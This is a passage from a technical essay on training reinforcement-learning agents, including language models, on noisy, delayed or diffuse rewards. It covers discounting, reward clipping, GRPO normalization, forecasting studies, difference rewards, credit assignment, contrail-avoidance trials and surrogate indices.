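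A discount applies per step, so the length of time it covers depends on how long each step lasts. A common choice, 0.99, gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, or about four days for a thermostat that decides every hour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained agents to tune an evolutionary search algorithm, found that performance tended to drop when episodes ran longer than the horizon.

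A serious argument for discounting is that an agent with little data estimates the distant future badly and may do better to ignore it. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed that when an agent plans with a model estimated from data, a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, even when the policy is judged over the true, longer horizon. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that for a common family of learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to rescaling the rewards and penalizing large value estimates. In 1,000 small random grid worlds, a lower discount factor gave better estimates when data were scarce. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between regions.

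These grids were only four squares wide, so the high-reward square was never far away. Diffuse goals often have later effects. To test the defence on them, suppose a decision affects 36 monthly rewards, each with independent noise of the same size. A monthly discount of 0.9 cuts the variance of the return by 85 per cent. Whether this helps depends on when the benefit arrives:

| When the benefit arrives | Trials needed with discounting, compared with none |
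|---|---|
| All in the first month | 0.15 times as many |
| Evenly over the 36 months | 2 times as many |
| All in the last month | 233 times as many |

Discounting makes early effects much easier to detect but steady or late effects harder, because it removes more signal than noise from the latter. If a decision brings a benefit of 1 in the first month and a harm of 3 in the last, the discounted total is positive, and no number of trials will correct the agent.

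The defence therefore holds when data are scarce and most of the effect comes early. Even then, discounting may be unnecessary, because Amit and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty on large parameters, which does not require a shorter horizon, worked about as well in the small grids. Developers who do discount can raise the discount factor as they collect more data. Theory offers little guidance on how fast to raise it, since *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that researchers have bounds on the bias from a short horizon but none on the variance.

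### Short windows and clipped rewards

A short measurement window leaves out late effects, which also changes the goal. If a health programme scores its calls by hospital stays over the next 30 days, its goal becomes reducing hospital stays within those 30 days.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves that a policy can be the best one inside the window and arbitrarily bad beyond it. In one example, a greedy action earns 1 point at each step, but using it even once triggers a penalty after the window closes. With 11 steps and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy scores 11 inside the window and −89 overall, while a patient policy scores 0 on both. In another example, the decisive action comes just before the recorded segment begins, so good and bad choices produce identical data, and even an infinite amount of data could not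 distinguish them.

Clipping limits how extreme a reward can be. *Winsorizing* is similar, but sets the limits at percentiles of the data, such as the 1st and the 99th. Both are reasonable when the extremes are errors, such as a step counter logging a million steps in an hour, but dangerous when harm is concentrated in rare extremes.

Suppose a new calling script benefits 999 patients in 1,000 by 1 point each, but the remaining patient stops taking her medicine and loses 2,000 points. The average effect is

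0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1.0,

so the programme should reject the script. If it clips losses at 100 points, the average becomes 0.999 − 0.1 = +0.9 and training favours the script. Clipping has also cut the variance from about 4,000 to about 10, so the wrong answer looks far more reliable than the right one did. Winsorizing at the 1st percentile is worse. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients are harmed, so it replaces their loss with the ordinary gain of 1 point, and the average becomes exactly +1. The programme is now training for the benefit to a typical patient.

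(Clipping updates, the safeguard discussed with random rewards, is a different operation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that it caused no systematic bias in their experiments on predicting random outcomes.)

### Predicting the return instead of waiting for it

*Bootstrapping* replaces most of the return with a prediction. In its simplest form, the algorithm uses

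*r* + *γV*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation and *V* is a learned *value function*, which estimates the return from there on. The chatbot can then learn at the end of a conversation instead of a year later. *V* also reflects many past users, so it varies much less than one user's actual year.

In effect, the agent now pursues a high *V*. Suppose that under the old chatbot, users who ended a conversation one standard deviation happier were 0.5 standard deviations better off a year later, mainly because contented people tend to be happy on both occasions. A *V* fitted to these data would predict that a flattering reply that lifts the user's mood by 0.1 standard deviations brings a long-term gain of 0.05. That is more than 1,600 times the effect of one good decision, and the true effect of the flattery might be zero. New outcomes can correct *V*, but they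 take a year to arrive.

Developers who have trained such a value function can instead use it as a baseline by subtracting it from the real return. This gives some of the variance reduction without the bias, because the proof above holds however wrong *V* is.

### Dividing by the group's spread

After subtracting the average reward, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which keeps updates at a similar size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this division also gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, because their rewards vary least. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is 0.5 for a question it gets right half the time and 0.1 for one it gets right 99 per cent of the time, so the easier question counts five times as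 much. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops this division, along with a division by answer length that had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers.

Davis and Recht found that when answers are simply right or wrong, standard GRPO approximately maximizes the average of arcsin √*p* rather than the average of *p*, where *p* is the model's probability of answering a question correctly. On that scale, raising *p* from 90 to 99 per cent on one question counts more than twice as much as raising it from 50 to 60 per cent on another. They add that the choice of scale doesn't change the best policy if the model can learn to answer every question correctly.

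Bereket and Leskovec invented 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with its own chance of a "yes", and trained a simple model to state that chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer, so honest forecasts scored best on average. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, pushed the forecasts to the limits of 1 and 99 per cent. The *calibration error*, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Both versions picked the likelier answer equally often, so a test of accuracy would have missed the problem. A Qwen model predicting the results of gene-editing experiments showed the same pattern, with a calibration error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

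Ye and colleagues derived the distorted target for large groups. Training aims at probabilities proportional to *q*/*σ*, where *q* is the true probability of an outcome and *σ* is the spread of the forecasts' scores if that outcome occurs. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80 per cent. With the logarithmic reward, the spread is proportional to 1/0.8 if the event happens and 1/0.2 if it doesn't. The target becomes

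0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

Once the forecasts reach 94 per cent, the same calculation gives a target of 98 per cent, and each repetition moves the target closer to certainty. The goal is now to predict the more likely outcome with certainty instead of stating its correct probability.

The division can hide rare harm as thoroughly as clipping does. Suppose seven of the eight answers in a group score 1 and the other scores −2,000. After the division, the bad answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. These values would be the same if the bad answer had scored 0.

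### Training on real forecasts

Forecasting is the best-documented case of training language models on noisy real-world outcomes. A model states the probability of an event, and its reward depends on whether the event happens. Most researchers use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

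In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw the questions once, in chronological order, because repeated passes let it memorize the results. With standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of its forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, 7.9 per cent were, but some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers attributed the extreme forecasts to the division, which they said erased the rare, large penalties that teach a forecaster not to be overconfident.

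They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions, penalties for gibberish and a learned baseline. On 1,265 new questions, the combined forecast from seven runs scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices. Some of the improvement came from combining forecasts.

Later projects kept the subtraction but dropped the division. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 events, with four forecasts for each. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, with research collected in advance. Ye and colleagues let their model search for news itself and had it forecast the same event on several dates, so they could use one outcome to score several decisions.

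| Project | Test and measure | Before training | After training | Equal odds on every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | 293 Metaculus questions, Brier score | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 |
| Thinking Machines | Metaculus tournament, points (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | 0 |
| Ye and colleagues | 230 events, Brier score summed over all options | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |

To find the source of their improvement, Ye and colleagues also gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained model's score was about 0.06 better. The articles it had found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668, so reusing each outcome across several dates helped too.

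The choice of reward also affects the noise. Mantic's researchers found training more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded. Honest forecasts are optimal under both, so this switch reduces variance without changing the best forecast. By contrast, *Future-as-Label* limited the logarithmic score by keeping forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, so its reward could not teach the model to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

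Another way to reduce noise is to train the model to predict the market's price, which reflects what traders believe, instead of the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, the blogger ivy0 found this more stable but switched to real outcomes because prices have their own limits and biases.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on live events. Each evening the models forecast up to 500 events due the next day, and a day later the system looked up the results and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days. But the system found no result in time for about 36 per cent of the questions and discarded them. This is another short window, since the models learned nothing from events that were postponed or reported late.

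*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model on 2,113 questions to search the web, and reports that it beat four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). This lead is weak evidence of success. All five models did slightly worse than always answering 50 per cent, although the questions were hard because the paper left out any that market prices showed as nearly settled. With 265 test questions, a gap of 0.002 would be statistically significant only if the two models' scores typically differed by less than about 0.017 per question. The improvement in calibration error, from 0.185 to 0.128, is better evidence that training helped.

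These projects show that language models can learn from noisy outcomes, but the outcomes were not diffuse. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent beats a forecast of 50 per cent by an average of 0.04 on the Brier score, with a standard deviation of 0.18. That is an effect size of 0.22, which about 165 such events are enough to detect. One of the chatbot's decisions has an effect size of 0.00003. Forecasting an event also doesn't change it, so any number of alternative forecasts can be scored against a single outcome. The chatbot's reply does affect what happens to the user, so her wellbeing a year later can be used to score only the reply she received.

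## Estimating what one decision contributed

If a chatbot's developers could estimate how a user would have fared after a different reply, they could score each reply by the difference it made. Much of the theory behind this approach comes from work on large teams of agents, where each agent's effect is hard to separate from everyone else's.

Suppose 100,000 thermostats learn separately, and each receives the region's total emissions as its reward. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how designers can turn one total score into a private score for each agent. Each agent should have a realistic chance of improving its private score, and the total should improve when the agents do so.

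### Two properties of a private score

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) defines two properties that an agent's private score should have. Scores are *factored* if, when only one agent changes its action, its private score always moves in the same direction as the total. *Learnability* is how strongly an agent's score responds to its own action, divided by how strongly it responds to the other agents' actions.

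The total is factored, but a single thermostat can hardly learn from it. A household's electricity bill is easier to learn from because it depends mostly on that household's own heating, but it is not factored, since the cheapest hour may not be the cleanest.

Let *G*(*a*, *z*) be the total when an agent takes action *a* and everything else is *z*. The *difference reward* is

*G*(*a*, *z*) − *G*(*c*, *z*),

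where *c* is a fixed comparison action, such as leaving the heating off. The second term does not contain *a*. If the agent switches from *a* to *a*′, its difference reward therefore changes by *G*(*a*′, *z*) − *G*(*a*, *z*), which is exactly the change in the total. This makes the difference reward factored, whatever the choice of *c*.

The difference reward usually improves learnability because both of its terms contain the other agents' effects, and any effect that does not interact with the agent's own action cancels. If the total is the sum of 100,000 independent contributions with equal variance, only one contribution's variance remains in the difference reward. The weather and the power plants' breakdowns also cancel to the extent that they add the same amount to both terms. The subtracted term is a baseline that uses everything the action did not influence, including the other agents'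 actions.

Wolpert and Tumer's best-known difference reward is the *Wonderful Life utility*, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. It subtracts from the actual total what the total would have been if the agent had taken a fixed action instead. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also describes the *Aristocrat utility*, which subtracts the average total over all the actions the agent might have taken. Under mild approximations, this is the most learnable difference reward.

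The average of the available actions can be a better comparison than no action. Suppose that heating a house at once emits between 1 and 3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, depending on which power plants the other homes' demand has started, and that delaying always emits 0.2 kilograms less. Compared with no heating, heating at once scores anywhere from −1 to −3. Compared with the average of the two actions, heating at once always scores −0.1 and delaying always scores +0.1.

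### The bar experiments

Wolpert and colleagues tested the Wonderful Life utility on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 simulated agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth *x*e^(−*x*/6), which peaks at six visitors and is close to zero when the bar is packed. The bar can take only 42 visitors a week comfortably, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and crowds the other 132 into the seventh. (This total takes no account of how the 132 feel about it.)

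The experiment compared three private scores:

| Each agent's score | Typical weekly total after 2,000 weeks | Weeks to reach the best total |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 | never |
| The total for all seven nights | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| The difference reward | 13.05 | about 200 |

When only one night had any value, agents that received the total needed 1,250 weeks, about five times as many as agents that received the difference reward. The difference reward was also easier to compute, because each agent only needed to know how many others came on its night.

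The equal share made the total worse over time, even though it looks fair and the shares add up to the total. Suppose six agents attend on Tuesday and an agent from the packed night considers joining them. Its share would rise from almost nothing to e^(−7/6), or 0.31. But Tuesday's value would fall from 2.21 to 2.18, because a night's value peaks at six agents. The equal share therefore rewards the move with 0.31, while the difference reward penalizes it by 0.03. Agents that pursue equal shares keep moving to emptier nights until all seven nights are overcrowded.

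Tumer and Wolpert got a similar result when agents had to choose a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancelled out. With 1,000 devices, agents that used the Aristocrat utility did up to twenty times better than a simple search, while agents that received the total struggled to learn.

### What single differences miss

Factoredness covers changes by one agent at a time. Tumer and Wolpert note that when no agent can improve the total alone, several agents might still improve it together. For example, Budolfson's T-shirt printer prints 5,000 more shirts if 4,000 extra customers arrive, but he would print just as many if any one of them had stayed at home. Each customer's difference reward is therefore zero, both before and after the crowd arrives. Difference rewards measure *d*, the effect of a single decision, much more precisely than the total does, but they cannot measure a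 *D* that appears only when many decisions change together.

Difference rewards also need not add up to the total. When exactly 50 people buy a chicken from Kagan's butcher, his order would fall by 25 birds if any one of them stayed home. Their difference rewards therefore add up to 1,250 birds, although he orders only 50. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, corrects this by averaging an agent's contribution over every sequence in which the agents could have joined, which here credits each buyer with one bird. But the Shapley value is not factored. If 67 people buy, it credits each of them with about three quarters of a bird, even though the butcher would order the same number without any one of them.

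### Credit in hindsight

Much the same problem arises when a single agent makes a long series of decisions and its designers need to separate the contribution of one decision from those of the others. They can rarely calculate the difference reward from a formula, because an early decision changes the situations that follow. *Hindsight credit assignment* instead works backwards from the outcome, estimating how much more likely it is that the agent took a certain action once the outcome is known.

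Suppose the health programme's agent chooses at random to phone 20 per cent of patients in similar condition. Among those who stay out of hospital, 22 per cent had received a call. The *contribution coefficient* of a call is

*p*(call | no hospital stay) / *p*(call) − 1 = 0.22/0.20 − 1 = 0.10.

By Bayes' rule, patients who receive a call are therefore 10 per cent more likely than average to stay out of hospital. The coefficient for not calling is 0.78/0.80 − 1 = −0.025. An action that makes no difference to the outcome gets a coefficient of zero, so the outcome does not affect its update or add noise to it.

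The original method measured an action's contribution to reaching a later *state*, a full description of the agent's situation. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, showed why this fails. A detailed state often reveals everything the agent did earlier. If a patient's record lists every phone call, the record at the end of the year shows whether a nurse called on 3 March. The coefficient is then 1/*p* − 1 for each action the agent took with probability *p*, and −1 for every action it did not take. These coefficients reduce the update to the return times ∇log *π*, which is the ordinary policy gradient with all its noise. Each call helped to produce that exact record, but it may have had no effect on the patient's health.

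COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, 2023) measures contributions to the reward instead. The test used a simulated track where an agent can pick up a key at the first step, then passes apples worth random amounts, and reaches a door with treasure behind it. Only picking up the key affects whether the agent gets the treasure, but the apples make its total reward vary. With the door 100 steps away and exact coefficients, COCOA learned to pick up the key almost immediately, while state-based hindsight did barely better than the ordinary policy gradient. Lengthening the track weakened the other methods' signals but hardly affected COCOA, because it learned that the key contributes nothing to the apple rewards.

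COCOA works less well when it cannot tell rewards apart. When some apples were worth exactly as much as the treasure, the version that identified rewards by their value did noticeably worse, though a version that used learned features of the rewarding object still performed well. COCOA's estimates also become noisy again if every situation has its own reward value, because the reward then reveals as much about the agent's past actions as the state does.

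Hindsight helps when most of the noise comes from rewards that the decision clearly did not affect, but a year of wellbeing cannot be separated into affected and unaffected rewards. Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to give either of two replies, and the better one raises wellbeing by 0.00003 standard deviations. Among users who end the year above the median, 50.0006 per cent will have received the better reply. A model would need data from billions of users to distinguish this from 50 per cent, so hindsight does not avoid the sample-size problem.

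### Credit for language-model agents

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Standard GRPO gives every token in a run the same credit. This works tolerably for a single answer to a math problem. But an agent that repairs software may take 100 turns and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and GRPO gives the tokens that choose the right tool the same credit as those that format the output.

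Several methods in the survey derive from the difference reward. C3 replaces one turn with a default action, uses a language model to estimate how the run would have ended, and subtracts that estimate from the actual result. SHARP uses approximate Shapley values to divide credit among cooperating agents. The SHARP paper reports average improvements of 23.7 per cent over single-agent systems and 14.1 per cent over other multi-agent systems.

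Another approach, used by GiGPO, is to find moments in different runs when the agent saw exactly the same thing and compare what happened after each choice. But situations that look the same can differ, as when a closed cupboard contains a mug in one run and nothing in another. In *SHADOW*, Liu, Lu and Yang (2026) separate such situations when the same action leads to different results, and score each action by how much it improved the agent's position. They trained Qwen models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

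| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld, 7-billion | WebShop, 1.5-billion | WebShop, 7-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.1 | 71.4 | 76.3 |
| SHADOW | 96.1 | 97.7 | 76.6 | 81.5 |

These are large gains from better credit assignment alone, but both tests are simulations, which researchers can restart from the same point as often as they like. They couldn't do that with the user who quarrelled with her sister, because she will never be in exactly the same situation again.

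Zhang sets out when such comparisons measure a real effect. If an experimenter can restore the exact situation before a decision, try two actions and continue in the same way after each, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Otherwise, even the sign of the effect may be impossible to determine. Suppose a log shows that nurses phoned half the patients and that nobody went to hospital, but the nurses chose whom to phone by a sign of illness they did not record. The calls may have kept everyone who received one out of hospital, or those patients may have been fine anyway and calls would have harmed the others by alarming them. More data of the same kind cannot show which is true, because both possibilities produce the same log. An agent that chooses at random whom to phone and records the probabilities avoids this problem, but it still needs enough patients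 to estimate the effect.

### When the comparison comes from a model

Outside a simulator, researchers have to use a model to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang calls the resulting credit "model-relative" and says it remains a proxy unless researchers check it against real interventions or can justify strong assumptions about their data.

How much the model's errors matter depends on which terms of the difference reward it estimates. Suppose developers use the user's actual wellbeing for the first term and a model only for the second. If the model's estimate uses nothing that the reply influenced, it acts as a baseline, and its errors add noise but no bias. But subtracting the baseline removes only the variation that the model can predict. A model that explained 99 per cent of the variation in a region's daily emissions would reduce the time needed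 to detect one house's delay from 390 trillion days of each kind to 3.9 trillion.

Taking both terms from the model removes all the noise, but it also removes the real outcome from the reward. The model's errors now differ from one action to another, so training pushes the policy towards actions the model overrates. The training score will still look excellent, because the agent can learn the model's predictions quickly and precisely.

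### Two ways to count the carbon in electricity

For a thermostat, both terms almost have to come from a model, because no meter shows what the grid would have emitted without one house. A simple reward multiplies the electricity the house uses each hour by the grid's *carbon intensity*, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. *Average intensity* is the hour's total emissions divided by all the electricity generated. *Marginal intensity* is the extra emissions that one more kilowatt-hour would cause.

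The two can lead to opposite choices of hour. Suppose coal plants emit 900 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants 400. At four o'clock, wind and solar power are plentiful and the coal plants have spare capacity. By five, demand has risen, the coal plants are at full capacity, and gas plants are meeting the rest.

| | Four o'clock | Five o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and nuclear | 70% | 50% |
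| Coal | 30% | 30% |
| Gas | 0% | 20% |
| Average intensity | 270 | 350 |
| Plants that meet extra demand | coal | gas |
| Marginal intensity | 900 | 400 |

If a house delays 0.4 kilowatt-hours of heating from four o'clock to five, emissions rise by 32 grams according to the average figures. According to the marginal figures, they fall by 200 grams, because the delay replaces coal power with gas power. A thermostat trained on average intensity would learn to heat at four and raise the emissions it was supposed to lower. A data centre that postpones flexible computing jobs until cleaner hours can make the same mistake.

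Average intensity is like the equal share in the bar problem. It divides the hour's emissions evenly among all the electricity used. The shares add up to the true total, so it is useful for reporting a company's emissions. But it isn't factored, because a user's share can fall while the total rises. Marginal intensity is a difference reward for a small change in demand, so it is the better guide for controlling one thermostat.

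Marginal intensity is harder to establish. The grid operator can measure what each plant generated, but which plant would have responded to one more kilowatt-hour must be inferred, and two models may give different answers. The figure also applies only to small changes. If 100,000 homes each delay 0.4 kilowatt-hours, they move 40 megawatt-hours to five o'clock. Suppose the gas plants can supply only half of this, and oil-fired plants that emit 800 grams per kilowatt-hour supply the rest. The homes then save 12 tonnes instead of the 20 calculated from the marginal figure. Over several years, a regular shift in demand could also affect which plants companies build or close. Neither kind of intensity accounts for the offsetting effect of a cap-and-trade scheme.

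Checking the model against total emissions would be a slow way to find an error, because even the combined effect of a delay by all 100,000 homes would take more than two centuries to detect.

### Rerouting flights to avoid contrails

In aviation, researchers can check part of the model's account. Contrails, the white lines behind aircraft, form in cold, humid air and can spread into clouds that trap heat. *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (McDermott, 2026) reports that contrails cause 1 to 2 per cent of the Earth's warming, a figure from the research organization Contrails.org. A plane can often avoid making contrails by flying slightly higher or lower. Many contrails are visible in satellite images, but nobody can measure how much one flight warmed the planet, so researchers always estimate it with a model.

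In 2023, American Airlines pilots who used Google's forecasts made 54 per cent fewer contrails across 70 flights, according to Google's *Our new study explores how AI can reduce the climate impact*. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomized trial on the airline's flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each route to the treatment or control group. When a treated flight was forecast to cause high contrail warming, the planning software offered dispatchers (the staff who plan flights) an alternative route, which they could accept or ignore.

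| Flights | Number | Reduction in contrails against control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible flights in the treatment group | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1 to 20.3% |
| Dispatcher chose the contrail plan | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7 to 46.0% |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1 to 75.3% |

The 112 flights behind the 62 per cent figure were not a random sample. Dispatchers said they used the contrail plans less when they were busy, and the storms that keep them busy may also affect contrails. Sankar and colleagues therefore compared each flight's actual path with an ordinary plan that the software had drawn up for the same flight, and found a reduction of 49.2 per cent. This comparison removes the differences between flights, but nobody flew the ordinary plans, so their contrails come from the forecast instead of a satellite.

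The 11.6 per cent figure keeps the benefit of random assignment, but it is larger than the rerouted flights can easily explain. Flights with contrail plans made up 15 per cent of the treatment group, so a 29.5 per cent reduction among them accounts for only about 4.5 percentage points. The rest probably reflects chance or differences between the groups. The significance test shuffled individual flights, although the trial had assigned whole routes for weeks at a time. Flights on the same route in the same fortnight share much of their weather, so the interval is probably too narrow.

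The trial's main measure was the length of contrails visible to satellites, because models of the warming from individual contrails are not yet well validated. For the forecasts, the researchers multiplied the chance of a contrail by the average simulated warming for that place, season and time of day. The time of day matters because contrails warm the planet at night but may cool it during the day. An agent that minimized contrails could therefore do harm by removing the cooling ones. The researchers reduced this risk by concentrating on evening and night flights. When they applied the same warming averages to the contrails detected by satellite, they estimated that warming fell by 13.7 per cent across the treatment group and by 69.3 per cent on the 112 flights.

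The size of the modelled warming matters as well as its sign. The planning software added forecast contrail warming to fuel and its other costs, priced at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so it could choose a route that cost up to $500 more to avoid contrail warming equivalent to 10 tonnes. If the model overstated the warming tenfold and the whole $500 went on fuel at $800 a tonne, the flight would emit about 2 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide to avoid the equivalent of 1. In the trial, the 112 rerouted flights used practically the same amount of fuel as the control group, so this did not happen on any large scale.

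Satellite images are a much better check than a model alone, but they are not entirely independent of it. The forecasting system was trained on contrails that an earlier version of the trial's detection software had matched to flights. If that software tends to miss contrails in certain conditions, the forecast may send flights into those conditions and the evaluation may count them as successes. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the total reduction is probably smaller than 62 per cent if rerouting has less effect on contrails the satellite cannot detect. They cite an estimate that, in otherwise clear skies, contrails visible to the satellite at some point account for 57 per cent of contrail length but 97 per cent of the heat that contrails trap.

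Newer trials rely on modelled warming to different degrees. Cathay Pacific flew more than 80 contrail-avoiding flights in a trial that began in late 2025, and GreenAir News reports Google's estimate that this cut their contrail warming by roughly 40 per cent. *Operation Blue Skies*, which the British government and Google launched in August 2026, will study a whole airspace over two winters, with air traffic controllers moving some flights over the north-east Atlantic up or down by as much as 2,000 feet. About 10,000 flights will pass through on the test days. The project's technical lead at Google, quoted by McDermott, says rerouting 1 to 5 per cent of them should show a significant reduction in contrails across the airspace. The trial combines modelling with aggregation. Flights are chosen using a forecast, and the total number of contrails shows whether the choices worked, but the effect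 on warming will still have to be calculated.

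## Intermediate targets: choosing and weighting them

The contrail trial and HeartSteps both relied on intermediate targets, using contrails in place of warming and steps in place of better health. The simplest way to use such a target is what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. If earlier chatbot features kept 60 per cent of their first-week effect on users' mood after a year, the developers might estimate the next feature's one-year effect by multiplying its first-week effect by 0.6.

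This works only if the new feature's effect fades the way the effects of earlier features did. Every intermediate target depends on some assumption of this kind, and statisticians have worked out what the assumptions are.

### Surrogacy and comparability

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which a clinical trial can measure an early sign of success instead of waiting for the final result. Let *A* be the action, *S* the intermediate target, *X* the person's background and *Y* the true outcome. *Surrogacy* holds if, among people with the same *X* and *S*, *Y* has the same distribution whichever action they received. If *S* in the health programme is whether a patient keeps her next appointment, surrogacy requires that similar patients who kept the appointment are equally likely to end up in hospital, whichever phone script the nurses used.

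*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates the condition into two requirements. The action's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the target, and no unobserved factor may influence both the target and the outcome. A common summary of the condition includes only the first requirement. Adding more short-term measurements to *S* makes the first more plausible, but the second can still fail.

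Old records are useful only if they also meet the condition of *comparability*, meaning that the target predicts the outcome in the same way in the records as in the new trial. Comparability would fail if the clinic had since hired better doctors, because each appointment would now prevent more hospital stays than the records suggest.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang turned these conditions into a method that many technology companies now use. As Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, explain, it combines two sets of data. The old records contain *S*, *X* and *Y*, but need not show which action each person received. The new randomized trial contains *A*, *S* and *X*, but it is too early to observe *Y*. The method has three steps:

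1. Use the old records to estimate the average outcome for each combination of target and background, *μ*(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]. This function is the *surrogate index*.
2. Calculate the index for each person in the trial.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference estimates the long-term effect.

Suppose that out of every 1,100 patients in the programme's records, 560 kept their appointment and 540 missed it. Of those who kept it, 38 (6.8 per cent) went to hospital within a year, compared with 62 (11.5 per cent) of those who missed it. In a trial of a new script, 640 patients out of 1,100 keep their appointment. The index predicts that about 96 of the 1,100 will go to hospital within a year, instead of 100.

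The index also removes noise, because most variation in hospital stays is unrelated to attendance and the index leaves it out. Detecting a fall of four stays per 1,100 patients directly would take about 110,000 patients per group, but detecting the rise in attendance that causes it takes only about 740.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index against revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimate of the effect was indistinguishable from the estimate based on actual revenue. The researchers also trained some policies on the index and others on short-term revenue. Those trained on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. Short-term revenue was therefore more useful for predicting long-term revenue than as a training target.

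### The surrogate paradox

An action can make the outcome worse even when it raises the target and raising the target improves the outcome for everyone. This is the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose the programme's patients include 1,000 sturdy people and 100 frail ones. Keeping an appointment lowers a sturdy patient's chance of a hospital stay from 6 to 4 per cent and a frail patient's from 80 to 30 per cent. The new script is quicker, which suits sturdy patients, but some frail patients cannot follow it.

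| | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy patients who attend, out of 1,000 | 500 | 600 |
| Frail patients who attend, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total attendance | 560 | 640 |
| Hospital stays, sturdy patients | 50 | 48 |
| Hospital stays, frail patients | 50 | 60 |
| Total hospital stays | 100 | 108 |

For the same patients as in the previous example, the index predicted four fewer hospital stays, but the new script causes eight more. An agent trained on attendance would adopt the script, and a trial with 1,100 patients per group would confirm that attendance had risen. Detecting the extra stays would take about 25,000 patients per group.

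Surrogacy fails here because the relationship between attendance and hospital stays changed with the script. Of the patients who missed their appointment, 11.5 per cent went to hospital under the old script and 15.7 per cent under the new one, because more of those who missed it under the new script were frail. If the programme recorded frailty and included it in *X*, the index would predict exactly the right number of stays in each group, 48 among the sturdy patients and 60 among the frail ones.

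The paradox can also arise when patients don't differ, if the action causes harm by a route that doesn't involve the target. Suppose a flattering reply improves a user's mood, which raises her wellbeing a year later by 0.05 standard deviations, but also makes her less likely to call her sister, which lowers her wellbeing by 0.08. The index includes the gain but not the loss.

### Hidden causes and noisy measurements

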